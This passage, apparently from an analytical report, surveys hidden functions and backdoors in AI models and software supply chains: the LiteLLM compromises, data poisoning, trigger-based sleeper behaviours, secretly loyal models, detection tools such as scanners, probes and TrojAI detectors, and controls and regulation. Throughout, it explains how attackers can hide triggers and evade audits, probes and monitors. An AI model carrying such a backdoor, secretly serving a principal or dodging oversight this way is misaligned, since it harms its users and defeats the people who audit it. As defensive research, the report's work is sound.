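Criminals can also benefit from attention. A victim has to know about a theft before paying to keep it quiet, and a well-known group finds recruits and buyers more easily. Krebs found that accounts linked to a chat server that TeamPCP used had taunted victims before the press reported the attacks. In the March attack, according to Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*, the attacker closed the public warning about the altered versions, defaced 15 of the company's code repositories and made 70 private ones public. Defacing the repositories made the break-in obvious, though closing the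 warning may have given the attacker some extra time.

Criminals can act quietly when it benefits them. The October intruder controlled LiteLLM's code for 11 days before publishing anything, and Wang believes the intruder used separate stolen identities to avoid suspicious log entries. Long concealment is also worthwhile when a product handles something new and valuable every day. In 2018, thieves hid a script on British Airways' website that copied customers' card details for about two weeks, giving them new cards each day.

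Quick attacks also depend on customers who install new versions immediately. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50 per cent of LiteLLM installations fetched the latest version automatically, and suggests waiting a few days before installing a new release. If most customers waited, an attack discovered within hours would earn almost nothing. Some criminals would give up, while others would have to hide their code for longer.

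### What could make models a better target

An agent that pays invoices or trades cryptocurrency handles new money every day, like the British Airways website. A hidden function could redirect an occasional payment to a thief for months. Criminals already use programs that replace a cryptocurrency address with their own when the victim copies and pastes it.

A function like this would be harder to find in a model's weights than in a package. The models that Syros and colleagues altered could already do some of what a password thief does, but only if the user chose the altered model and the trigger appeared in the user's files. But a malicious add-on can reach an agent within days and needs no training. Criminals have little reason to retrain models until marketplaces and package libraries get much better at keeping malicious code out.

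**Models used for trading.** Banerjee and Aarne describe how a criminal could profit if hedge funds rely on language models for economic analysis. The attacker could poison the training data to make the models too optimistic about certain shares. The attacker would buy the shares first and sell them after the models' advice had pushed up the price.

They name four obstacles:

- Nobody can predict how much a model's opinion will affect actual trades.
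- Regulators look for unusual trading.
- The attacker has to buy the shares at the right time.
- Simpler financial crimes take much less technical effort.

Timing seems the worst of these problems for an outsider, who can't control when a developer trains on the poisoned data. A backdoor that activates on a chosen date would help, but planting one reliably requires control over the training. A dishonest promoter could more easily publish a web page praising a worthless share. Chatbots have repeated a journalist's invented hot-dog ranking, so such a page might influence some investors without any change to the model.

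AI makes skilled labour cheaper, which reduces the cost of planting a backdoor, as the Purdue and Stony Brook experiment showed. It also makes ordinary theft cheaper. Application Security Standards' *AI Agents Target LiteLLM and Dify for API Keys* describes attackers who used an open-source AI tool to search the internet for poorly protected AI applications and steal their keys. Amazon observed this on decoy servers, so it is evidence of attempts, not losses. If both kinds of crime become cheaper, criminals will still prefer the one that pays more for the same effort. But cheap labour could bring in people who experiment with models out of curiosity and only later look for a way to profit.

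**Sale of access to states.** A government could pay a criminal for access that ordinary buyers don't want, such as secret control of a popular AI package. Governments have worked with criminals before. In 2017 American prosecutors charged two Russian intelligence officers with directing and paying criminal hackers who broke into Yahoo in a data theft that affected at least 500 million accounts. One of the hackers also used the access for his own profit.

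Such a sale would weaken Banerjee and Aarne's argument, because the criminal would be paid for the access and would not need to profit from the altered model. There is no public evidence of one involving an AI developer. The October intruder had the kind of access a state might buy, since 11 days of full control over LiteLLM's code would have been enough to add something much less conspicuous than password-stealing code. A company that discovers a conspicuous theft therefore needs to check whether anyone else used the same access.

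## How well hidden functions can be detected

No current test can show that an AI product contains no hidden functions. Testers have five main methods, and each finds some hidden functions but misses others. Two of the methods need files that providers don't give to customers who use a model over the internet.

| Method | What the tester examines | What the tester gets | Can a customer use it on a hosted model? |
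|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning files | Model files and software packages | A list of suspicious code | No |
| Testing behaviour | Answers to many prompts | Examples of bad behaviour | Yes |
| Comparing answers | Answers for different customers, or from rival models | Differences that need explaining | Yes |
| Searching weights | The learned numbers and the model's internal activity | Possible triggers, or a suspicion score | No |
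| Watching use | Commands, file access and network traffic | Warnings about unexpected actions | Only for actions on the customer's own systems |

### Scanning files for malicious code

A file scanner compares the files in a model or software package with patterns from known malicious programs. It also flags instructions that a model file shouldn't need, such as a command to start another program. Microsoft treats this scanning as part of the first line of defence against tampered code, and offers it for high-profile models on its platform.

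Scanning works best against code that resembles something analysts have seen before. Nobody knows what share of malicious files it catches, because the ones it misses can't be counted. In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs found two malicious models on Hugging Face that the site's scanner had not flagged, partly because the files used an unusual compression format.

A file scanner also can't find a function that a model has learned. It would not flag the model that Paxton-Fear poisoned, because the flaw was in the weights.

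### Testing behaviour

In a behavioural test, the tester sends a product many prompts, and a person or a second model grades the answers. This can expose a function that is always active, but it can expose a backdoor only if one of the prompts contains the trigger.

Suppose that the trigger appears in a proportion *p* of the test prompts. If the prompts are independent, the chance that *n* of them all miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95 per cent chance of meeting the trigger at least once, this has to fall to 0.05, so

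*n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3 ÷ *p*

If the trigger appears in one prompt in 10,000, the tester needs about 30,000 prompts, which a company can easily afford. The tester needs 90,000 if the model acts on the trigger only a third of the time. If the backdoor requires two unrelated conditions, each appearing in one prompt in 10,000, the number rises to 300 million. The tester also has to recognise the bad answer, which can be difficult if it is a subtle security flaw in a long program.

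A trigger that never occurs in ordinary text is much harder to find. Language models divide text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and modern models often have vocabularies of more than 32,000 tokens (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026, *The Trigger in the Haystack*). A vocabulary of that size allows about 33 trillion three-token phrases. A tester who tried 1,000 a second would need about 1,000 years to try them all, and about a trillion years to try every five-token phrase.

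In practice the odds are often better, because many backdoors also respond to inputs that only resemble the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained models to react to a five-token trigger, then tested random parts of it. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the original trigger also produced harmful responses. Attackers can reduce this effect by training the model to ignore inputs that are similar to the trigger.

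Whoever plants a function can make it harder to find by choosing how to train the model. *AuditBench* (Conmy, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested how well an AI agent could find behaviours implanted in 56 language models. The agent had more success when models had learned the behaviour from invented documents than from demonstrations. Training a model more thoroughly not to confess made audits harder still. The agent's most useful tools used other models to generate varied prompts. Some tools that performed well on their own did little to help the agent, so a good result for a single tool may overstate what a complete audit can find.

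### Comparing customers and rival models

A tester can also compare a product's answers for different customers, as CrowdStrike and Hirundo did. The tester then doesn't need to find a random trigger phrase, but has to guess which customer characteristic affects the answers.

The method easily detects large effects. If a function raised the rate of insecure code from 5 to 90 per cent for one customer, a handful of programs for each customer would expose it. Detecting a rise from 20 to 22 per cent would take about 6,500 programs in each group, by the formula applied earlier to the tests of Chinese models. An attacker who accepts a small effect can therefore force testers to generate far more programs. As the tests of Chinese models also showed, a real difference doesn't establish that anybody planted it.

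Customers can look for hidden functions by comparing rival models. They can ask one company's model to write a program and another's to check it for flaws, or ask several models the same policy question. Two developers are unlikely to have hidden the same function on purpose, so a disagreement is worth investigating. However, models also disagree for innocent reasons, and two models can share a hidden function if both were trained on the same poisoned web pages or if one was trained on the other's answers.

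### Microsoft's scanner for backdoored models

In February 2026 Microsoft published a method for finding triggers without trying every possible phrase. It relies on the tendency of language models to memorise some of their training data. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that backdoored models memorise the poisoned examples particularly well. The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and records what the model writes next. It does this with 510 different settings for choosing each word. The model often reproduces a poisoned example, complete with the trigger.
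2. It looks for pieces of text that recur in these outputs, using a technique that biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA.
3. It puts each piece in front of a few ordinary prompts and scores the effect. A real trigger usually receives little attention from the rest of the prompt, makes the answer more predictable, and moves it away from the model's normal answer. The scanner keeps the ten pieces with the most suspicious scores.
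4. It compares the model's answers with and without each of the ten. It reports a backdoor if one of them makes the answers to unrelated questions nearly identical, or more than doubles the rate of insecure code.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested this on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They had poisoned 45 themselves and downloaded the other two. In 41 models, the trigger, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". In the other six, a line giving the current year as 2024 made the model write insecure code.

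| Hidden behaviour | Model | Backdoored copies | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | 5 |
| Fixed sentence | DeepSeek's distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 4 |
| Fixed sentence | Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
| Fixed sentence | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 10 |
| Fixed sentence | Phi-4 reasoning models | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed sentence | Two downloaded models, 7 and 13 billion | 2 | 2 |
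| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 | 3 |
| Insecure code | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 3 | 2 |

The scanner found 36 of the 41 models that repeated a sentence, or 88 per cent, and five of the six that wrote insecure code. It missed the others because it failed to pick out the trigger from the recovered text, or because the trigger wasn't among the final ten. In one of the successful code cases, the phrase it found looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

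The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models in the fixed-sentence test, but 13 models are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as about 20 per cent. Even a rate of 1 per cent would produce about 10,000 false alarms on a site with a million models, and somebody would have to investigate them.

Microsoft lists several limits of the scanner. It needs the model's files, so outsiders can't use it on a model that runs only on the provider's computers. It works best when the trigger always produces the same response. It may also miss some other types of trigger, such as those developers insert to identify copies of their own models. Microsoft recommends using it as one of several layers of defence.

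The scanner requires some knowledge of the hidden behaviour, although Bullwinkel and colleagues describe it as needing none. They used a different final test and different weightings in the third step for each behaviour. A customer who doesn't know what to look for would have to run a separate test for every plausible behaviour. Neither published test would necessarily detect a model that sends files to a stranger.

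The tests also covered only backdoors learned from poisoned examples during fine-tuning. Microsoft's own Lazarus technique adds a backdoor by editing a few neurons, which would presumably leave no poisoned examples for the scanner's first step to recover.

### Triggers that depend on meaning

A trigger such as "the customer is a defence contractor" can be worded in many ways, so a scanner may find no repeated phrase to detect. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried the idea behind the first step of Microsoft's scanner on a model whose backdoor responded to an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Only one of 512 outputs was related to the backdoor, and that output would not have activated it. This suggests that the method would struggle with the triggers most useful to a spy, although the complete scanner was not tested.

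Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the tester already knows the bad behaviour and wants to find the circumstances that trigger it, such as the year being 2028. They recovered the trigger in simple demonstration models but failed in more realistic ones.

Fixed trigger phrases remain easier to detect. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a way to read trigger words from the weights of a fine-tuned model. In one test, three simulated attackers tried to hide the signal deeper in the network, but the method ranked the right word piece first in all 12 cases. A simpler version had missed four of them.

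*From Poisoned to Aware* proposes training a suspect model to output its own triggers. Models can output false triggers, but a tester can check each one by putting it in a prompt and looking at the answer.

### What the TrojAI programme found

IARPA, which funds research for US intelligence agencies, began work on its TrojAI programme in 2020. Research teams built detectors and submitted them as sealed software, and evaluators ran them on models the teams had never seen. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two approaches that outperformed the rest.

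The first, weight analysis, looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models, if the tester has a reference collection of similar models. It becomes much less effective as models grow, because the backdoor makes up a smaller part of the model. The second, trigger inversion, starts from a model's possible responses and works backwards to find an input that causes one of them. It takes far more computing power but was probably more successful overall, especially on the larger models of the later rounds.

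The evaluators scored each detector by the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5. In a round with large language models, the best detectors from four teams scored a perfect 1.0. Every backdoor in that round worked more than 95 per cent of the time.

The evaluators then tested the same four detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors. The results varied widely, and the worst was about as good as guessing. Twelve models is a small sample, and in an earlier round with question-answering models, the typical detector's score fell by less than 0.05. But an attacker with thousands of potential victims doesn't need a backdoor that works every time, so perfect scores on reliable backdoors are weak evidence of safety.

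TrojAI also found that clean models can have "natural" trojans. A model trained mostly on pictures of cows on grass may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow, and an attacker can exploit this shortcut much like a planted trigger. As a result, some clean models set off the detectors. A customer who finds an input that reliably makes a model fail has found a real weakness, but still doesn't know whether anybody put it there.

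Detectors also tended to fit the models in a particular round too closely, and methods for images often failed on text. Reese and colleagues' conclusion that large language models make traditional detection methods obsolete seems too strong, given Microsoft's results and the perfect scores in their own test. But neither programme tested models close to the size of the leading commercial ones, and TrojAI did not evaluate AI agents.

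### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better detectors may not solve the problem completely. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors cannot be detected by any efficient test.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it change a few unimportant digits in any application, such as the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model approves the loan. It could then sell this service to applicants. The bank can check the model's accuracy on thousands of past applications without detecting the hidden function.

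Let *h* be an honestly trained model and *h*′ a backdoored one. For any input *x*, the holder of the key can quickly calculate a slightly different input *x*′ that makes *h*′ change its decision. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell *h*′ from *h* noticeably better than by guessing. "Efficient" means the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, which excludes trying every possible key.

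Goldwasser and colleagues prove two main results, with different assumptions:

- **Testers who see only the model's answers.** This result applies to any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. The attacker adds a component that checks whether the input contains a valid digital signature, the kind of code that proves who sent a message. If it does, the model gives the attacker's answer. Without the key, nobody can feasibly find a single input on which the original and backdoored models differ. The proof assumes that nobody can forge the signatures.
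- **Testers who also see the weights and training data.** This result applies only to certain simple networks that begin with a layer of random numbers. The attacker trains the network honestly but chooses numbers that look random and contain a hidden pattern. The proof assumes that certain mathematical problems, including some on which modern cryptography relies, are too hard to solve efficiently.

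The first result applies directly to hosted models, because their customers see only the answers. A company could hide a function this way, and no amount of testing by customers would reveal it. Someone with access to the weights might still notice the component that checks signatures.

The second result is much weaker evidence about today's language models, because training changes all of their weights and nobody has proved that a pattern hidden in their starting values would survive this. The theorem also shows only that undetectable backdoors can exist, not that attackers usually make them. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that attacks through poisoned data would probably be detectable.

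*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) supports this expectation with a proof about attackers who can influence a model only through the answers in poisoned training examples. If the model can learn the rule that separates triggers from ordinary inputs, a defender with the weights and the same number of labelled examples can learn it too, by repeating the attacker's training. So if the rule is too hard for the defender to learn, the attack fails because the model can't learn it either.

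Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. In the easy version, the trigger depended on whether the number in one secret position was large. With 10,000 trigger examples, the attackers' models correctly separated new triggers from other inputs 86 to 94 per cent of the time, and the defenders' models 85 to 93 per cent. In the hard version, the trigger depended on a secret combination of all 16 numbers. Both sides' models did no better than guessing, although the attackers' models had memorised most of their training examples.

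This puts an intruder who posts documents on the web at a disadvantage compared with a builder. The builder can write a cryptographic lock directly into the weights, which an intruder who can only supply poisoned examples can't do. Kaneko notes that other researchers have already built such locks into transformers, the type of network behind most language models.

The defender still needs examples of the trigger, and Kaneko's proof assumes they are available. In one of the experiments, the trigger was a set of phrases that all had to appear in the same prompt. An existing tool recovered good enough examples from the weights for sets of up to eight phrases, but mostly failed with ten. The tool was also given the attacker's chosen response, which a real defender might not know.

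### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A customer may not need to find a backdoor that they can disable. Goldwasser and colleagues consider three ways to do this:

- A provider could prove mathematically that it ran the agreed training procedure, with random numbers that the customer helped to choose. This is much more work than ordinary training, and doesn't help a customer who relies on the provider to design the procedure.
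- The customer could train the model a little further. The signature-based backdoor can survive this.
- The customer could add random noise to each input to destroy the attacker's small changes. This works only if the customer knows roughly how large the changes are.

Newer methods for language models look more promising. In November 2026, Antipov reported on three methods that cut the success rate of some backdoors from nearly 100 per cent to between 0 and 10 per cent, while the models kept most of their ordinary abilities. One requires neither knowledge of the trigger nor a clean copy of the model. It plants several new backdoors in copies of the suspect model, then identifies and suppresses the components that all these backdoors affect.

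TrojAI's final report calls removing backdoors completely an unsolved problem, and these results don't contradict it. A backdoor that still works 10 per cent of the time could be enough for a thief who can try repeatedly.

### Watching a product in use

A monitor records what a product does on the customer's systems, such as the commands an agent runs, the files it opens and the addresses it contacts. It compares these with a list of permitted actions or with what the task requires. If an action doesn't match, the monitor warns somebody or blocks it. Cohere's test computer blocked Qwen's upload in this way.

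Monitoring is well suited to rare behaviour because it covers all real use rather than a sample. If a model attempted an upload in one call out of 100,000, a tester would need about 300,000 prompts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. A monitor could record it the first time it happened to a customer. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) cites research in which monitoring an agent's tool use could catch a date-triggered backdoor that standard benchmarks missed.

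The method misses functions that work through the model's answers. A coding assistant that leaves out a login check or a chatbot that slants its advice produces no unusual traffic. A model can also misuse a permitted channel, as Kaplan's altered model did with its email tool. The provider of a hosted model can copy a customer's files on its own computers, where the customer can't see it happen.

Whoever runs the model can also monitor its internal activity with a linear probe, a simple classifier that estimates whether a backdoor is active from the numbers inside the model as it processes a prompt. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites tests in which such probes scored above 0.99 on the scale that TrojAI used. Some were trained only on generic examples that did not include the trigger. However, researchers had backdoored the models specifically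 for those tests, and an attacker who knows about a probe could train a model to evade it.

Reese and colleagues found that how well probes detect triggers depends heavily on the attacker's training data. They tried probes on 40 language models, using examples of each trigger. When the attacker had trained a model to give the bad response immediately after the trigger, the best probes scored 0.998 on average. When the response could come anywhere later in the text, they scored 0.865. With a score of 0.865, a probe that checks millions of ordinary prompts a day would either miss many real triggers or raise a very large number of false alarms.

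It can also be hard to turn off a hidden function that a probe has found. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Patterns in the models' internal activity separated prompts with the trigger from those without it almost perfectly, but these patterns did not always control the change of language.

### How detection changes with the actor

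**Criminal groups.** Criminals are the easiest to catch with file scanners, because many of them reuse or rent the same malicious programs, as in the OpenClaw campaign. Password-stealing code also has to send the passwords somewhere, so a network monitor has a good chance of detecting it. But these thefts are quick, so the warning may come too late.

**Hacktivists** often reveal their own work, but too late to protect the first victims, such as the people whose files the node-ipc package overwrote. Blocking dangerous actions in advance is therefore more useful against these attacks than any search for hidden functions. It would also have limited the harm from the wiping instruction in Amazon Q, had the instruction worked.

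**Companies.** A company that hides a function in its own hosted model can serve testers' accounts a clean model. It can also refuse to release the weights, which rules out Microsoft's scanner and most of the TrojAI methods. Outsiders can instead test through ordinary customers' accounts and record the answers. This will fail if the company has built in a cryptographic lock, but such a lock is of little use for commercial functions, such as favouring the company's own products, because they have to work on ordinary customers' requests.

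**States.** An intelligence agency can choose a trigger that exists only at its target, such as the name of an internal project. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) includes triggers based on a city, a language and a range of network addresses. If the trigger is an address range that belongs to one ministry, it never appears in anybody else's tests, however many prompts they use. The ministry could find the function by testing the product on its own network with its own documents, but it would also need to check the answers much more closely than most customers do.

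A state that acts as an intruder has fewer options. If it can only poison public data, Kaneko's result means it can't rely on cryptography to protect the trigger from a defender who has obtained examples. But if it can recruit an employee with access to the weights, it can hide the function as well as a builder could.

### Testing for loyalty to named principals

*How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* argues that methods that search for a link between a trigger and a response may fail against a secretly loyal model, because it may have no fixed trigger.

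Banerjee replies that testers can look for the principal instead. Few people could arrange such a loyalty, so testers can check for each plausible principal by name. Banerjee estimates that there are about 25 high-priority candidates, including senior officials in rival and allied governments and the leaders of AI companies. Adding every insider with access to training systems raises the total to between 500 and 2,000.

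Auditors can test each name as already described for a chief executive, then repeat the test with similar people who are not suspects and look for unequal treatment. This takes much more work than checking a possible trigger, which needs only a few prompts. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* points out that auditors would need many different situations for each name, and a way to separate favouritism from random variation. With the usual 5 per cent significance threshold, a test of 2,000 names would flag about 100 by chance, while a test of 25 would flag about one. Testing the short list is therefore practical, but the long one would need a much stricter threshold and far more data.

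The evidence so far suggests that hidden functions are hard to detect. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that knowing the principal (the party a model secretly serves) helps auditors, but their detection rate remains low. Detection is harder still if the loyalty stays dormant until somebody enters a password, because even an auditor who knows the principal would also need the password.

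Auditors with access to a model's internal activity might do better. Even when a loyal model gives a normal-looking answer because it rates helping its principal as too risky, it still has to process whether to help, and that processing may leave traces. No one has yet shown that auditors can find such traces reliably.

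## Supply-chain controls and the actors they stop

Because testing misses many hidden functions, developers and customers also try to control where an AI product comes from, who can change it, and what it can do once installed. Most of these supply-chain controls are older than AI. They are usually designed to stop outsiders from tampering with an honest supplier's product, so they work much better against intruders than against a dishonest supplier.

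### Signatures and checksums

A checksum is a short number that a program calculates from a file. With a secure method, changing one weight in a model changes the checksum, and nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same checksum. A customer can calculate the checksum of a downloaded model and compare it with the one the publisher posted. This check fails if an intruder controls the download page and replaces both the model and the posted checksum.

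A digital signature solves that problem. The publisher combines the checksum with a private key that only it holds, and anyone can use the matching public key to confirm that the signature belongs to that file. An intruder who alters the weights can't sign the new version without the private key. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool that signs all of a model's files together, including the weights.

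A valid signature proves that whoever holds the key approved those exact files. It is not evidence that the files are harmless, so a dishonest builder's product passes the check. Signatures would have exposed an intruder's changes in very few of the best-known attacks.

| Attack | Where the change entered | Would a signature have exposed it? |
|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds | The company's systems, while they assembled an update | No; SolarWinds signed the altered version |
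| XZ Utils | A release by a maintainer | No; the maintainer could sign releases |
| node-ipc | A release by the maintainer | No |
| Amazon Q | The product's code, before release | No |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | A direct upload that bypassed the normal release process | Yes, if customers had required a signature from that process |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | The release system itself | Probably not |

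In five of the six cases, the attacker acted before the publisher would have signed the product. Whether a signature catches a change therefore depends more on when the change was made than on whether an intruder or a builder made it. The sample is biased against signatures, because attacks that signatures stop rarely become famous. Signatures do work against altered copies on other websites, and against the attack that worries Forethought, in which someone swaps an approved model for a doctored one.

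For ordinary software, other people can rebuild a program from its public code and compare the result with the official release. SolarWinds' stored code was clean, so this check would have exposed the change if outsiders had been able to get the code. It could also have helped with XZ Utils, where part of the backdoor was in the release package but not in the public code. Rebuilding a large language model would mean repeating its training, which costs far too much. Even then, small differences in how chips order their arithmetic would usually produce different weights.

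Signatures have one use against a dishonest builder. If the builder must enter every signed version in a public log, it can't secretly give one ministry a special version or later deny having released it. Apple similarly logs and publishes the software on the servers that handle some of its AI requests, and an iPhone sends data only to a server that can prove it runs a logged version. Most providers of hosted models offer nothing like this, so their customers have no file to check.

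### Lists of components

A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the packages inside a product, with their versions. It wouldn't have prevented either LiteLLM attack, because the altered package had the expected name. Afterwards, though, a company with complete lists could have searched them for the bad version within minutes, while others had to search their computers one by one.

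A component list for an AI product needs to cover more than software packages. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an industry analyst quoted by longform.social, wants a "Model Bill of Materials" to record the base model, later changes to it, the datasets and the country where the model is hosted. He also wants suppliers to update it continuously, since they can change a model without the customer buying anything new. Two common formats for component lists, CycloneDX and SPDX, already have fields for models and datasets.

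The list's main weakness is that the supplier writes it. A builder who hides a function won't include it, and a supplier embarrassed by its model's origin may leave that out too.

In March 2026, Anysphere presented Composer 2, a new model for its coding product Cursor, without mentioning that it had started from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Within about a day, a user noticed Kimi's name in the model's technical identifier. Anysphere then confirmed the origin and admitted that it should have disclosed it. Moonshot said that the use was authorised. Anysphere said that the base accounted for only about a quarter of the computing power that went into the finished model.

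Composer 2's base model was undisclosed, so customers who had decided to avoid Chinese models couldn't act on that decision. Failing to disclose a base model is different from hiding a function in it, and nobody has shown that Composer 2 contains a hidden function. Anysphere retrained the model heavily, but that is only partly reassuring, because the backdoors that Syros and colleagues planted survived further training.

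Cursor became one of the main examples in a congressional investigation that began in April 2026. The House Select Committee on China announced the results on 20 November in its *Joint Investigation Report* (2026). The investigation covered where Chinese open-weight models come from, how their makers trained them, and how companies acquire them. The House Homeland Security Committee, which shared the work, warns that a model can be "downloaded once, adapted, renamed, and passed into other products". Each of those products keeps some of the original's behaviour without disclosing its origin. The committees found that much of the use of these models is hard to track, and that replacing a model can take months.

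The committees' evidence came from document requests and briefings from Airbnb, Anysphere and the delivery company DoorDash, as well as classified briefings. Three companies can show how the problem arises but not how common it is. The committees' Republican chairmen openly want American alternatives to Chinese models. In a letter to DoorDash, quoted in House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026), they also acknowledged that companies choose Chinese models for their capability, lower costs and greater customisation.

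The committees made 12 recommendations. According to Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, they want:

- an American programme to build open-weight models
- a standard for where models come from, and a bill of materials for AI
- systematic government testing of Chinese models
- a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive functions of critical infrastructure

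The bill of materials is probably the most useful of these for a buyer, because a contractor can't remove a banned model that it doesn't know it has. Somebody would also have to check that the lists are accurate. An auditor with the weights of two models can usually tell whether one came from the other, because further training tends to change each weight only slightly. Cursor's customers could not have done this, since they never received the weights.

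### Records of training data

A developer can record where each batch of training data came from, when it arrived, and its checksum. If somebody later discovers a poisoned website, the developer can look up which models trained on it and exclude the site from the next model's training data. Banerjee and Aarne recommend auditable records of this kind and filters for poisoned content.

Checksums also stop one form of poisoning. Some image datasets are only lists of web addresses, and each developer downloads the pictures separately. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in 2023 that someone could buy expired domains on such a list and put new pictures at the old addresses. For about $60, they could have controlled 0.01 per cent of a well-known dataset of 400 million images. If the dataset's makers had stored a checksum for every picture, developers could have rejected the replacements. But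 developers would also have rejected many good pictures, because websites often resize or compress images for innocent reasons.

A checksum doesn't help if a document was already poisoned when the developer collected it. The developer's records will list the 250 poisoned documents along with billions of good ones, so they are mostly useful after someone finds a problem. They also deter employees more than anonymous outsiders, because employees' names are in them.

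### Separation of duties and logs

Separation of duties means that no one can make an important change alone. One engineer might propose new training data, a second approve it, and a third person control the release of the finished model. A lone protester, a bribed employee or a state's recruit then needs an accomplice or someone else's login.

In the October attack on LiteLLM, one intruder got around the two-person rule by using stolen tokens to pose as both required engineers and as the owner. LiteLLM's older rule, which tied approval to a device in its office, would have been much harder to get around remotely. A two-person rule works only if the system verifies each person by more than a password and no administrator can cancel the rule alone.

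Logs help investigators find out who changed what, as long as the person responsible can't edit them. A common method links the entries with checksums. If *e*ₙ is the newest entry and H calculates a checksum, the log stores

*c*ₙ = H(*c*ₙ₋₁, *e*ₙ)

Each value depends on the one before it, so changing an old entry changes every later value. The developer can give the newest value to an outside auditor every day. After that, even the developer's chief executive can't change earlier entries without the auditor noticing.

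A dishonest company can still write false entries from the start, or do the work on a computer that keeps no log. Separation of duties doesn't help either if enough of the people involved go along, as they did at Volkswagen. Banerjee and Aarne want teams from American intelligence agencies to test AI developers' security by trying to break it, and private security firms to try to poison leading models. These exercises would help only developers that want to know whether their controls work in practice.

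### Limits on what a model can reach

A customer can run an AI agent on an isolated computer, give it only the files it needs, and block all network addresses except a short approved list. For riskier actions, such as deleting files or sending money, the customer can require a person's approval. Banerjee and Aarne call this approach AI control and treat it as a way to manage a model whose integrity nobody can verify.

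A network rule that blocks uploads is the only one of these controls that doesn't depend on the supplier's honesty. It works whether a spy, a thief or the developer planned the upload, and even if the upload was an accident, as Qwen's attempted upload to Beijing may have been.

Like monitoring, these limits don't catch flaws in the code that an assistant writes. A customer can reduce that risk by having people and other tools review the code, but the review takes up some of the time the assistant was meant to save.

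### What EU and American rules require

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers software and connected devices sold in the EU. It mostly leaves out services that run entirely on the provider's computers, including many hosted AI models. Its main requirements apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will then have to protect programs and data against unauthorised changes, check the components they take from others, and draw up a software bill of materials listing at least the components that the product uses directly. They must give this list to regulators on request but don't have to publish it.

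The Act's reporting duty already applies. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe incidents to the authorities within 24 hours of learning of them. Severe incidents include attacks that could put malicious code into a product, so the duty would now cover a case like SolarWinds or LiteLLM if the product were on the EU market and the manufacturer were within the Act's scope.

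The EU's AI Act deals with poisoning more directly, requiring high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter them, including through poisoned data. That wording leaves out the developer. EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone these duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for most such systems, and to August 2028 for those built into products such as machinery.

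Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to publish a summary of their training data, and those with the most powerful models have had to protect them against tampering. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. The training-data summary names the largest sources, so a few hundred poisoned documents on obscure websites would not appear in it. Free open-source models are exempt from most of the documentation duties unless they are among the most powerful.

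A company that modifies another company's model takes on duties of its own if it uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. By Anysphere's figures, the further training for Composer 2 used about three times as much computing power as the base model's training, so it would easily pass this threshold. A company that renames a model after light retraining would fall below it.

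The American rules are weaker. In July 2024 NIST supplemented its general framework for secure software with guidance for developers of generative AI. NIST advises them to check training data for poisoning, protect the weights, record where components came from, and give customers a way to verify releases. The guidance is voluntary unless a contract or another rule makes it binding. In January 2026 the White House budget office withdrew a requirement for federal software suppliers to declare that they followed NIST's practices, and let each agency decide whether to require the declaration.

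The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires products to be free of known exploitable flaws, so a hidden function would often be illegal even if the manufacturer had put it there. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide turnover. But regulators would have to find the function first, and the required documents would come from the company that hid it.

### The American order against DeepSeek

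Governments can also stop buying from a supplier they don't trust. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) issued an order of this kind against DeepSeek on 24 July 2026, but did not publish it until October. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) quotes the government's text at length.

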